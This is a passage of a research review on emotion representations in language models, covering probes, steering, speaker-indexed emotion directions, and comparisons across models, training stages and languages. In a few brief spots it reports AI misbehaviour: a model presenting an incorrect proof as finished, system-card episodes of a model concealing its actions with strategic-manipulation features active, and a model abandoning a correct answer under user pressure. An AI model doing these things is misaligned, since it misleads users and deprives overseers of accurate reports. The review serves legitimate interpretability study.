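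Presa and Oliveira searched with only five scenes per emotion. If several exciting scenes take place at festivals, a festival feature will look like an excitement feature, even in texts without emotion words. Lee and colleagues and Sofroniew and colleagues made this mistake less likely by using larger collections that pair every emotion with every topic. A feature that promotes the word "festival" might still respond to more than festivals, because the words a feature promotes differ from the texts that activate it. Checking this would require testing the feature on exciting scenes at home and dull scenes at festivals.

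### Emotions or kinds of situation?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, raises the most general objection, which is that models may represent situations by features such as how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories will partly match these representations. In that case, the "desperate" vector would be an imperfect measure of having run out of options.

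Peiris offers no new experiments and relies on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report Anthropic published with the model. In one episode, the model tried to prove something that could not be proved. The "desperate" vector rose while the model was stuck and fell when it settled on a trivial solution. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong proof hard to explain in terms of emotions, but people are often satisfied with work that is wrong, so the episode fits both accounts.

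Peiris proposes a more useful test. The system card describes episodes in which the model concealed what it was doing, and reports active SAE features for concealment and strategic manipulation but no results for emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors stayed flat in these episodes, the model would have important representations of the situation that the vectors don't capture. That would show that the vectors are incomplete, though even a complete set of emotion vectors wouldn't need to cover every strategy.

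If emotion directions are only a partial proxy, removing them should do limited damage to performance on related tasks. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested this for sentiment in two small Qwen2.5 models in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*. They built directions for eight emotions from Reddit comments, then removed the space spanned by those directions from the models' activations while the models classified other texts as positive or negative. As a control, they removed random spaces, adjusting the strength so that both removals changed the activations by about the same amount.

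On tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing random ones in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and by 1.10 points more in the 3-billion-parameter model. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction. These effects are small, although the directions contained enough information for a trained probe to classify about 89% to 91% of the tweets correctly. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results don't establish a mechanism specific to emotion. However, the removal affected only one layer, so later layers could have recovered some of the information. Sentiment is also easier to judge than emotion.

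The situational account is harder to separate from the ordinary one for emotion inference, because people also infer emotions from situations. Cases where someone doesn't feel the usual emotion for a situation can help separate them. Someone who has unknowingly taken a dangerous dose is in danger but not afraid, and a skydiver may be delighted by a fall that would terrify most people. The fear vector represents danger if it is equally active whether or not the person knows about the dose, but something much closer to fear if it becomes active only once the person finds out.

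## Does the model keep track of whose emotion it is?

Sofroniew and colleagues tried something close to the overdose test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one prompt, a user says they feel "really great" and have no pain after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active than for a safe dose of 1,000 mg, mainly in the later layers, and the difference already appeared on the user's own words. The user is evidently not terrified, so the vector doesn't represent the user's emotion here. It seems to track how alarming the message would be to someone who knows what the dose means.

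Models can represent a character's beliefs separately from what a better-informed reader knows. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes probes for two 7-billion-parameter models that processed stories about characters with false beliefs. Some probes detected the character's belief and others detected an all-knowing observer's belief, with the observer's generally easier to detect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along these directions also changed the models' answers, even on tasks not used to train the probes. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that many attention heads in a model for video also reflect the character's belief. So Claude may well represent that the user sees no danger, even if the "terrified" vector doesn't reflect it.

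The problem is harder when a text describes two people, because the model has to tie each emotion to the right person. If the activation at the end of "She is calm but he is furious" contained only the sum of the two emotion directions, v(calm) + v(furious), it would be the same for "He is calm but she is furious". A probe could then detect that someone is furious but not who.

The emotion vectors by themselves don't specify a person. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude "How does he feel?" without saying who "he" was, and added an emotion vector to the activations as the answer began. This made the matching emotion word more likely. The same vectors had the same effect after "How do you feel?", where the answer is about Claude. The model apparently gets the emotion from the vector and the person from the rest of the text. Alternatively, the vector may just raise the logit of the emotion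 word.

### The user's emotion and the reply

In most conversations, the user's emotion and the emotional tone of the reply are similar, so it is hard to tell which one a vector reflects. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different tone from the user's. In one, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing. In another, the user has just put an entire retirement fund into a new cryptocurrency.

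They read the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of readings correlated at only 0.11. The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user had expressed. Readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average readings over the first 20 tokens of Claude's reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. Claude's reply to the cryptocurrency investor, for example, began "I'm concerned about this decision."

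The vectors therefore mostly reflect the user's message while the model processes it, and the coming reply just before the model answers. This complicates the evidence for inference, because the researchers took their readings at the colon in the original tests with implied emotions and changing doses. A high reading for fear may partly reflect the alarm Claude was about to express.

The exact figures deserve some caution. The researchers used only eight prompts, chosen because the two emotions should differ, so 0.11 is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The colon also comes right before the reply, and if some vectors are more active than others throughout the Assistant's turn, that alone would raise the correlation between any two points in it.

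The three correlations also barely fit together. Write r(u,c) for the correlation between the user's message and the colon, and r(c,a) and r(u,a) for their correlations with the answer. If all three come from the same data, then

r(u,c) ≥ r(c,a) · r(u,a) − √[(1 − r(c,a)²)(1 − r(u,a)²)]

With 0.87 and 0.59, the right-hand side is about 0.12, slightly more than the reported 0.11. Rounding could explain the gap only if the readings over the reply were almost exactly a weighted sum of the other two. More likely, the researchers calculated 0.11 from a different selection of emotions or a different token of the message. The general pattern doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

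### What the later layers add

Sofroniew and colleagues also followed single sentences through the layers. They used two versions of a message from someone married for ten years, who wrote that things had been "really hard" lately in one and "really good" in the other. Both versions continued with the same words about a big anniversary party. At "hard" and "good", the activity of the "happy" vector differed most between versions in the early layers. During the identical text, the difference nearly disappeared in the early layers but remained in the late ones. It peaked at "throwing", continued at a low level through the description of the party, and was large again at the colon, when the model had to choose between congratulating a happy couple and advising a struggling one.

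The model's response to negation changes similarly with depth. When a user reported "not feeling" an emotion, the vector for that emotion was about as active at the emotion word in early layers as when the user did feel it. In later layers, its activation in the negated version fell almost to zero. At the end of the user's statement, though, even early layers distinguished the two versions. Tigges and colleagues had found much the same with negated sentiment words. An emotion vector read in an early layer may therefore indicate an emotion that the text explicitly denies.

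The best evidence that the model links emotions to particular people comes from 16 texts in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence mentions both of them again. When "her" referred back to a calm friend, the "calm" vector was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The word "her" expresses no emotion, so the model must have retrieved the friend's calmness from the earlier text.

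To understand "She is calm but he is furious", a reader has to keep track of whose emotion is whose. The emotion vectors are enough to show that the model does this, because the two emotions become active at different tokens. But the researchers only observed the activations. They didn't change the emotion at "her" to see whether the model would then misjudge the friend, so the model might answer questions about her in some other way.

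### The current speaker and the other speaker

In a conversation, a model often has to account for two people's emotions at the same token. An apology to an angry customer depends on the customer's anger, even though the person apologising is not angry. To look for separate representations of the two speakers' emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each with a randomly assigned emotion. For example, the human might be excited and the assistant melancholy. The lines had to make both emotions clear without naming them.

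They then extracted four sets of directions, each covering all 171 emotions:

| | On the human's turns | On the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Current speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Current speaker |

To get the direction for the human's fear on the Assistant's turns, for example, they averaged the activations on those turns across the dialogues in which the human was afraid. The two speakers' emotions were paired at random, so the Assistant was calm in some of these dialogues and angry or proud in others. Averaging should therefore mostly cancel out the Assistant's own emotions and leave whatever the activations encode about the human's fear.

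The two current-speaker sets were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker sets, but the directions for the current speaker and the other speaker were nearly at right angles. This solves the problem with the sum, because the sum now changes when the two people swap emotions. While a calm woman talks to a furious man, the activation contains current(calm) + other(furious). If they swap emotions, it contains current(furious) + other(calm).

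Both sets apply to the human and the Assistant alike. The direction for the current speaker's fear is about the same whichever of them is speaking. Replacing the two labels with generic names also made little difference. The emotions are arranged in much the same way in both sets. The original story vectors resemble the current-speaker directions more closely than the other set, although the agreement is weaker for "calm" and "loving". *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) calls these representations "relationally indexed", meaning that they depend on a person's role in the exchange.

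However, the other-speaker directions may not represent only the other person's emotion. When the researchers added the current-speaker direction for fear to Claude's activations after the greeting "Hi, Claude.", the reply sounded frightened. Claude offered reassurance when they added the other-speaker direction for fear, and apologised when they added the one for anger. Several other directions produced confused text, such as a reply welcoming the user to a luxury car dealership after they added "other speaker surprised".

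For six emotions with clear steering effects, the researchers listed the current-speaker directions closest to each other-speaker direction. The numbers are cosine similarities.

| Other speaker | Closest emotions of the current speaker |
|---|---|
| Angry | Sorry (0.36), guilty (0.34), docile (0.33) |
| Afraid | Valiant (0.27), paranoid (0.25), vigilant (0.22) |
| Nervous | Impatient (0.33), grumpy (0.32), irritated (0.30) |
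| Loving | Grief-stricken (0.30), heartbroken (0.26), overwhelmed (0.23) |
| Happy | Astonished (0.30), disgusted (0.29), horrified (0.27) |
| Proud | Amazed (0.29), surprised (0.29), thankful (0.27) |

Guilt is a plausible reaction to someone's anger, and courage to someone's fear, but horror is a strange reaction to happiness. The researchers acknowledge that the model writing the dialogues may have portrayed some pairs of emotions better than others. If it wrote horrified assistants most convincingly when the human was happy about something dreadful, the Assistant's horror would not have cancelled out and would have become part of the direction for the human's happiness.

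Across all the emotions, they also found that intense emotions in one speaker tended to go with calmer ones in the other (r = −0.47), while the two speakers' valence was nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.07). They suggest that the model may regulate the intensity of a conversation. Their only evidence is the geometry of the directions, so the correlation in intensity could have the same source as the link between happiness and horror.

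The published steering test used only the greeting, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the other-speaker direction to infer what the other person feels or only to choose a reaction. Asking Claude how the user feels while adding the direction for an angry user would help to distinguish these two uses.

### More than two people

Two sets of directions are enough for a dialogue, but a story may have eight characters. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied that case in *Slot Machines*, using personality traits instead of emotions. Lindsey also worked on the Claude study, so the two are not fully independent, but this one used a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Each of the 10,000 prompts described eight characters, with four sentences per character that implied one of 15 traits, such as brave, patient or calm.

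An ordinary probe looks for a trait along the same direction wherever it appears. Bogdan and Lindsey used several probes at once and let the training decide which of them to apply. If x is the activation at some token, the prediction for character c is

p = softmax(α₁W₁ᵀx + α₂W₂ᵀx + …)

where each W is a separate table of weights, a "slot", and the amounts α depend on the token and on which character the prediction is about. With one slot, accuracy over all characters and tokens was 30%, with chance at about 7%. A second slot raised it to 47%, and four slots to 56%.

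One slot specialised in the character the text was currently describing, and another in the previous character. The two slots' weights were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11). The current character's trait could be read almost perfectly and the previous character's easily, but accuracy dropped for earlier characters, except the first in the list. The same slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and neither slot was reserved for one speaker. It also made no difference if the assistant described itself.

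This agrees well with the emotion directions in Claude, except that the traits were arranged quite differently in the two slots, while Claude's emotions were arranged similarly for both speakers. But the researchers had chosen the 15 traits to be distinct, so there was probably less shared structure to find among them than among the 171 emotions.

Bogdan and Lindsey tested what the model uses each slot for. They took a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and changed what Bob's tokens represented about Alice, the previous character. If the new trait was the opposite of Bob's, the model became more likely to report that two neighbours in the list had conflicting traits, so it does use this slot to compare people. But when the model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, replacing the information about Alice on Bob's tokens had virtually no effect. The answer changed only if the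 researchers replaced the activations on Alice's own tokens.

If emotions work the same way, the model would identify the user's emotion by attending to the user's own words. It would use the other-speaker directions mainly to relate the two people, for instance to choose a suitable reaction. That fits the reassurance and apologies in the steering experiment. It would also mean that a probe can read the other person's emotion from tokens the model never uses to identify that emotion.

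Models can confuse who does what when a sentence relates two people to the same word. Given "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" and a second sentence that reversed the roles for drinks, Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at saying who prepares what. It did much better when each person had a separate sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded in both cases. "Alice fears and Bob loves spiders" has the same structure, so a model could recognise both emotions and still attribute them to the wrong people.

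### Is there a lasting emotional state?

A person who receives bad news usually stays sad while talking about something else. The earlier experiments on Claude had found emotions only where they were relevant to the current text or what came next, so Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a probe to detect a speaker's emotion at every token, even where it wasn't relevant.

The introduction to each training text stated which of 15 emotions a character felt. The character then expressed that emotion, hid it behind another, or talked about something else. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to identify the stated emotion from the activations on that character's turns. They mixed all the conditions for training and kept 10% of the data for testing.

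| What the character does | Accuracy (chance 7%) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story about a different emotion | 76% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 83% |

Sofroniew and colleagues reject these results as evidence of a lasting state, despite appearances, because the probe's activity was very low on ordinary documents and the passages that activated it most contained little recognisable emotion. They think the probe may have learned peculiarities of the training texts.

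The accuracies support this suspicion. A probe for emotion should do best when the character expresses the emotion openly, yet it did better in three of the four other conditions. In those three, a language model had been given the true emotion when it wrote the character's lines, and it may have left clues despite the instruction to hide the emotion. In the neutral condition, the conversations already existed and only the introduction was new, so the lines could not contain such clues. Accuracy was lowest there, at 39%. That is still far above chance, but the introduction had named the emotion, so the probe may have picked up a trace of that word rather than the character's emotional state.

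A related attempt to find hidden emotions had a similar result. The researchers wrote 100 dialogues for each of the 210 ordered pairs of a felt and a displayed emotion, and built vectors for the felt emotion. The vector for hidden anger was active when people denied being angry or said things were okay in a situation that would anger most people. When the researchers added the vector for hidden fear to a story about a man whose life was in danger, he claimed not to be afraid of anything. They call these "emotion deflection" vectors because they seem to represent the act of not showing an emotion. The vectors have little similarity to the ordinary vectors for the same emotions.

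Sofroniew and colleagues suggest two ways a lasting state could exist without such a probe finding it. The activations might encode it nonlinearly, or the model might retrieve it from earlier tokens through attention when needed. For every token, each attention head computes a key, which later tokens can match, and a value, which they can copy. The earlier sadness stays available in these keys and values, so the model doesn't have to represent it again at every token.

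Research on beliefs provides good evidence that models can work like this. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used short stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model had to answer what Carla believes her container holds. In a second story, the characters appear in the opposite order and the correct answer is "tea". The researchers patched the activation at the last token of this second story into the first.

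In Llama 3 70B, a patch after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the activation already contained the drink. But a patch at any layer from 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This effect was consistent over 80 pairs of stories. The patched activation must have contained something like "the first drink mentioned", which attention then used to fetch the first drink of the original story. So the model has only a reference to where the answer is before it retrieves the answer.

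Prakash and colleagues found that the model attaches similar references to the characters and objects, based on their order of appearance. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) had proposed a related scheme in which a model adds matching vectors to a person and to that person's attributes. "She" and "calm" would receive one matching pair of vectors, and "he" and "furious" another. Models probably don't rely on order alone. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) argues that they can also find a match through the words themselves, for example by looking for the group that contains "she".

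The late rise of the "calm" vector at "her" looks like the result of such a lookup. Patching could test this. If a researcher replaced the reference to the woman with the reference to the man before the lookup, the "furious" vector should become active at "her" in the later layers.

Recall is harder to distinguish from a lasting state, because a transformer needs attention both to retrieve information from earlier text and to carry it from one token to the next. One could stop the later tokens from attending to the original bad news but let them attend to the neutral conversation in between. If the sadness were still readable from the later tokens, the neutral tokens must have carried it. Zhang and Zhong report that emotion remains detectable after hundreds of tokens, but this fits both accounts, since a late token may have received the emotion from nearby tokens or copied it directly from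 the beginning of the text.

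## Do the findings hold across models, training stages and languages?

Most results on emotion inference come from open models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. A few studies use larger models, such as the work on trees of emotions in Llama 3.1 405B, but almost all the models studied are smaller or older than the strongest ones of late 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes emotion-vector readings, but the ones Peiris discusses come from the model's own attempts at a task and don't test how it infers emotion from text.

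Researchers have found emotions arranged by pleasantness in nearly every model they have compared. The depth at which this arrangement appears and the presence of a clear axis for arousal are less consistent across models.

### Two models and two sets of stories

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the mapping part of the Claude study in two small open models: Apertus 8B, whose training data is also public, and Google's Gemma 4 E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then read both models' stories. This helps to separate the effects of the model reading the stories from the effects of the stories themselves.

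At every layer, the researchers compared the first principal component of the emotion vectors with human valence ratings, and the second with arousal ratings. The table shows the highest correlation across layers, with the layer in brackets.

| Model reading | Model that wrote the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Apertus | 0.72 (23) | 0.17 (18) |
| Apertus 8B | Gemma | 0.76 (31) | 0.45 (26) |
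| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus | 0.79 (13) | 0.21 (40) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma | 0.83 (16) | 0.41 (31) |

Valence appears in all four combinations, with correlations about as high as Claude's (0.81). Each is the highest from 31 or 40 layers, whereas Claude's comes from one layer, but choosing the best layer can't explain correlations this high.

The correlations for arousal depend mostly on which model wrote the stories. With the Apertus stories, they are so low that, as the best of dozens, they could be chance. Both models do better with Gemma's stories, so the difference can't come from each model doing best on its own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity. If people rated the intensity of both sets, we would know whether the Apertus stories contain much arousal to detect.

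The valence correlation also changes differently with depth in the two models. In Apertus, which has 32 layers, it stays near zero for the first half of the network and passes 0.60 at layer 21. In Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 layers, it peaks early, and with the Apertus stories it falls almost to zero by layer 18. The overall arrangement of emotions in Gemma changes little around that layer, so valence has probably not disappeared. Another difference between the emotions may have become the largest, moving valence to a later component, much as arousal moved between components in Gemma 2. Predicting the valence ratings from several components at once could test this.

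### Twelve models with much the same map

Jeong compared more models but fewer emotions, testing 20 emotions plus "neutral" in the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Jeong gave all twelve the same short passages about people feeling each emotion. Vectors from different models can't be compared directly, because the models' activations have different lengths and their numbers don't mean the same thing across models. Jeong therefore compared the models' maps, using the same rank correlation as for reading and writing, over 210 pairs of emotions.

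Among five of the six instruction-tuned models (Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), pairwise correlations range from 0.74 to 0.92 and average 0.83. The two Llama models are the most alike. The sixth model, Gemma 3 1B, has correlations of 0.53 to 0.63 with the others.

Jeong offers three possible reasons for the agreement. Training to predict text may lead to this arrangement whatever the architecture, the models may have learned from much the same data, or the arrangement may be a property of the language itself. The agreement could also come from the passages, since every model read the same ones. If the passages for "afraid" and "nervous" happen to share a setting, all the models will place these emotions closer together. Giving each model a different set of passages would remove this source of agreement.

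Models with similar emotion maps can still behave differently. The maps of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B correlate at 0.81, but when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen abandoned its correct answer in eight of ten cases and Llama in two of ten.

### How two studies of one model can disagree

Agreement between models was high because Jeong treated them all the same way. The near-zero correlations between two maps of the same model, 0.02 in Mistral 7B and 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B, came from two versions of the procedure for stories that the models wrote themselves:

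| Choice | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Story prompts | Five | One |
| Stories per prompt | Ten | One |
| Next token | Always the most likely | Chosen at random by probability |
| Maximum length | 256 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Activation taken from | Middle of the story | Last token |
| Layer | Middle of the network | Layer that best separates the emotions |
| Chat format | Yes | No |
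| Average subtracted | Neutral stories | All emotions |

Jeong's text and a figure caption give different numerical precisions for the second version. Only the caption's description, in which both versions use 16-bit numbers, fits the results.

Jeong changed all eight settings together, so the experiment can't show which of them matter. The number of stories is a likely candidate, because a vector from a single story about fear reflects the plot as much as the fear. The first version's fifty stories per emotion may be only five different stories, each repeated ten times, because a model that always picks the most likely token should write the same story every time it gets the same prompt.

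With so few stories, the disagreement might be largely noise. Let R₁ and R₂ be the reliability of the two maps, meaning how well each would correlate with a second map made in the same way from new stories. Then, approximately,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

If the reliabilities are 0.81 and 0.04, the maps will correlate at only √(0.81 × 0.04) = 0.18, even if the model's underlying arrangement is identical in both cases. It would therefore help to repeat each version with new stories first, before changing one setting at a time.

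The choice of which average to subtract could also matter a great deal. Subtracting the average of neutral stories leaves in whatever emotional stories have in common, which can make joy and sadness look similar.

Numerical precision also affected the maps. Researchers often store a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 to save memory. When this was the only change to the first version, the 8-bit and 16-bit maps correlated at 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama. A difference between two published maps is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers used the same procedure, as Hollowell did in replicating the Claude map.

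### What assistant training changes

Models acquire most of their emotion map before instruction tuning. In Jeong's five similar families, the emotion maps of each model's base and instruction-tuned versions correlate at 0.92 to 0.985. Base models can also distinguish emotions in texts without emotion words, and did so slightly better than the instruction-tuned versions in all three pairs Keeman tested.

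Gemma 3 1B is again the exception, with a correlation of only 0.19 between its two versions. The base model's activations for twenty unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.997, so they pointed in nearly the same direction. Jeong proposes that the base model had not yet developed an organised map and that one formed during later training.

The evidence for this is weak. By Jeong's definition, a model distinguishes emotions well if the similarities between them vary widely, and they vary more in this base model than in any of the other eleven. The model's calculations also broke down from about layer 12 onward in the 16-bit format Jeong used. Hollowell had the same problem with Gemma 2 27B and switched to a different 16-bit format. The strange map might therefore come from numerical errors, as Jeong acknowledges.

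Sofroniew and colleagues studied the effect of training by applying the same emotion vectors to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its base model, taking readings at the colon just before the assistant's reply. The two models' readings correlated at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for challenging ones, such as one from a user who has cut off family and friends in favour of the AI. Training shifted the readings similarly for both kinds of prompt (r = 0.90). Readings for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" rose, while those for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" fell.

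The replies changed accordingly. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model said it was flattered, while the trained model said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

This shift probably concerns how Claude responds rather than how it infers the user's emotions. Readings at the colon mostly reflect the coming reply, and the shift was largest in the later layers, where the model forms its reply. Researchers could test whether training changes emotion inference by comparing the two models on the user's own words or on stories about other people.

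The comparison also assumes that each vector means the same thing in both models, which the similarity of their maps can't establish. If training rotated every emotion vector v in the same way, by a rotation matrix Q, then

(Qv)ᵀ(Qw) = vᵀw

for any two emotions, so all the cosine similarities would stay the same. The map would look untouched, but a vector from the old model would point in the wrong direction in the new one. The sensible readings from the base model count against a large rotation. A direct test would extract the vectors separately from both models and measure the angle between the two versions of each emotion.

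The gloomier tone may be specific to Claude. Hollowell cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo were similarly prone to expressing distress, and instruction tuning made Gemma more prone to it. Developers train their assistants differently, so there is little reason to expect the same emotional shift in each.

### Reward and valence

Perhaps valence appears in so many models because it is part of something broader than emotion. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026), Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained several models to navigate a maze designed to have no emotional associations. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and punishments, and then extracted one vector from the rewarded routes and another from the punished ones.

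The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. The punishment vector promoted words for failure and impossibility and resembled the vectors for negative emotions. Steering with it on unrelated tasks made the models describe themselves more negatively, express uncertainty and refuse requests. According to Hollowell, the line between reward and punishment matched the valence axis of emotion vectors with an R² of 0.948, where 1 is a perfect fit.

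This axis had similar effects in models that had never seen the maze, so maze training did not create it. The effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced the rewards with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples. Han and colleagues interpret the axis as the model's estimate of how well or badly things are going relative to its goals.

For emotion inference, this raises the possibility that a valence probe detects success and failure in general. Such a probe would usually give the right answer, since people tend to be pleased when things go well. But it might be wrong when someone welcomes another person's failure, such as a writer who is delighted that a rival's business collapsed. A direction that represents the writer's emotion should indicate a pleasant emotion in that case, while one that represents how well events turned out might not.

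### English and Chinese words

Wu and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of languages. They collected emotion-related SAE features for Chinese and English in both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and chose the words for each emotion from large word-association surveys in each language.

A regression model was trained to predict people's valence and arousal ratings of 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words from each word's features, and was tested on words it had not seen. Features activated by emotion words in both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the full set did, while features activated by emotion words in neither language did significantly worse. A regression trained on one language also worked in the other, though less well than in its own. Valence was easier to predict than arousal.

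The shared features are weaker evidence of a common emotional code than they may seem. In Gemma's ninth layer, each language's set contains about half of the 16,384 features, so two random sets of that size would share about 4,000. The features outside both sets may also do badly because single words rarely activate them. A fairer comparison would use features that are active equally often but have little to do with emotion.

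The transfer between languages is more convincing because the regression was not trained on ratings in the second language. Its lower accuracy there could be due to differences between speakers as much as to the model. If English and Chinese speakers disagree about how exciting a word is, a regression trained on English ratings cannot predict the Chinese ratings perfectly. The correlation between the two groups' ratings of matching words would show how much accuracy is possible.

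But ratings of single words don't test whether a model can infer an emotion from a situation. A model could place the Chinese words for "grief" and "funeral" correctly and still misread a Chinese story in which someone is relieved by a death.

### Beyond English texts

There are smaller signs that emotion vectors work across languages. In Claude, the five tokens that the "surprised" vector promotes most include 震, a Chinese character used in words for shock. In Gemma 2 27B, the emotion vectors also promote words from several languages, although they were derived from English stories. These observations show that the vectors influence words in other languages, but not that the model infers emotion by the same steps when it reads those languages.

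Reichman and colleagues report that their emotional subspace in open models generalises across datasets and languages. But they steered with 40 directions, and languages could arrange emotions differently within a space that large.

Patching activations between languages would test the process itself. A researcher could take the activation at the last token of a Chinese prompt about the tyrant's death and put it into the English prompt about the dog. Both prompts would ask the model to choose from a numbered list of emotions. If the answer changes from the number for sadness to the number for relief, some of the information is in a form that both languages share. The lists should be in different orders so that the patch can't succeed by copying a number.

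Even a successful patch would not settle which emotions to include. Wu and colleagues used the same 26 categories for both languages, so a Chinese emotion without an English counterpart could not have its own category. They give the German word *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of solitude in the woods, as an example of what translation can miss. More familiar words can also differ in meaning from their usual translations, as "disgust" and the German "Ekel" do.

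The human ratings are similarly limited, because the valence and arousal scores behind the Claude and Gemma 2 maps come from 300 people, all from a single population, whom Russell and Mehrabian surveyed in the 1970s. A model that matches these scores has learned how some English speakers rated emotion words at that time. To test whether it can infer other people's emotions, researchers would need speakers of several languages to describe events and choose the emotion labels themselves. Texts that readers from two cultures label differently would be the most informative, because a model that always gave the English readers' answer would be applying one culture's expectations to everyone.

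## Do the findings show that models represent emotions, or have them?

"The model represents fear" may mean only that a probe can distinguish fearful texts from others, or it may mean that something inside the model functions as fear does in a person. Each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A probe can decode the emotion from activations | It predicts the emotion on new texts |
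| The model uses this information | Its answers get worse when a researcher removes this information and nothing else |
| The activation stands for the emotion | It can be wrong about the emotion, and correcting it corrects the answer |
| The state works like an emotion | It changes attention, choices and motivation as emotions do in people |
| The model feels the emotion | Researchers have no agreed test |

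*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of a thermometer, which carries information about temperature. A thermometer doesn't feel the cold, so carrying information about an emotion can't be enough to show that a model has it.

### Testing one probe

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for a representation, taken from the philosophy of cognitive science. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. We can apply these criteria to one of Tak and colleagues' linear probes, which predicts the writer's emotion from the layer 10 activations of Llama 3.2 1B at the last token of the prompt.

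The information that activations h carry about an emotion label Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once we know the activation. Apart from sampling error, a probe's average loss on new texts can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. With eight equally common emotions, H(Z) is 3 bits, so a probe with a loss of 1 bit would show that the activations carry at least 2 bits.

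The probe at layer 10 clearly meets this criterion, but the criterion is easy to meet. The model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the emotion than the text does. The layers only change how easily a simple probe can read that information. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that even averaged static word vectors are enough to decode emotion concepts from stories that never name the emotion. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that the implications of a good probe score are less obvious than researchers often assume.

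Harding describes an ideal ablation for testing whether a model uses its representation of an emotion. The ablation should make every plausible probe for the emotion less certain, leave the results of probes for all other properties unchanged, and make the model worse at its task. The knockouts in Llama 3.2 1B are too crude for this, because removing a layer's attention output removes everything that attention adds there, including information about the topic. Steering is more precise. Adding the probe's direction for an emotion after layer 9 often produced the chosen label, which is good evidence that later layers respond to that direction. Meeting Harding's standard would also require showing that probes for the topic still gave the same results.

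In models that process both images and text, Xing and colleagues compared emotion vectors with random directions of the same size and with directions at right angles to the emotions. In one of their three models, adding a vector built from images raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by about 5 and lowered that of the other five by about 1.5 on average. The vector's effect was therefore specific to one emotion and not just a general disturbance of the model.

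Harding's example of misrepresentation is a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. For emotion, suppose the model labels the text by the writer who was proud of a funeral service as sad, and the probe at layer 10 also detects sadness. If shifting the activation there towards pride, and changing nothing else, makes the model answer "pride", then layer 10 misrepresented the writer's emotion. Tak and colleagues couldn't run this test because they excluded the model's errors. Shu, Singh and ElSherief corrected many wrong labels by rescaling SAE features, but this may only have made the model more likely to answer "disgust" in general.

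Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the misrepresentation criterion. Harding uses misrepresentation to explain failure, but a system can also fail by using an accurate representation badly. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto misaligned with the compass will reliably get lost. Yetman instead requires the information to play a causal role in robust behaviour across more than one task, as a map helps a driver get from any point in the city to any other. By this standard, an activation that only affects the answer to "What are the inferred emotions?" is a fairly weak representation of emotion. It would be a better one if it also affected the advice the model gives and its predictions of what a character will do next.

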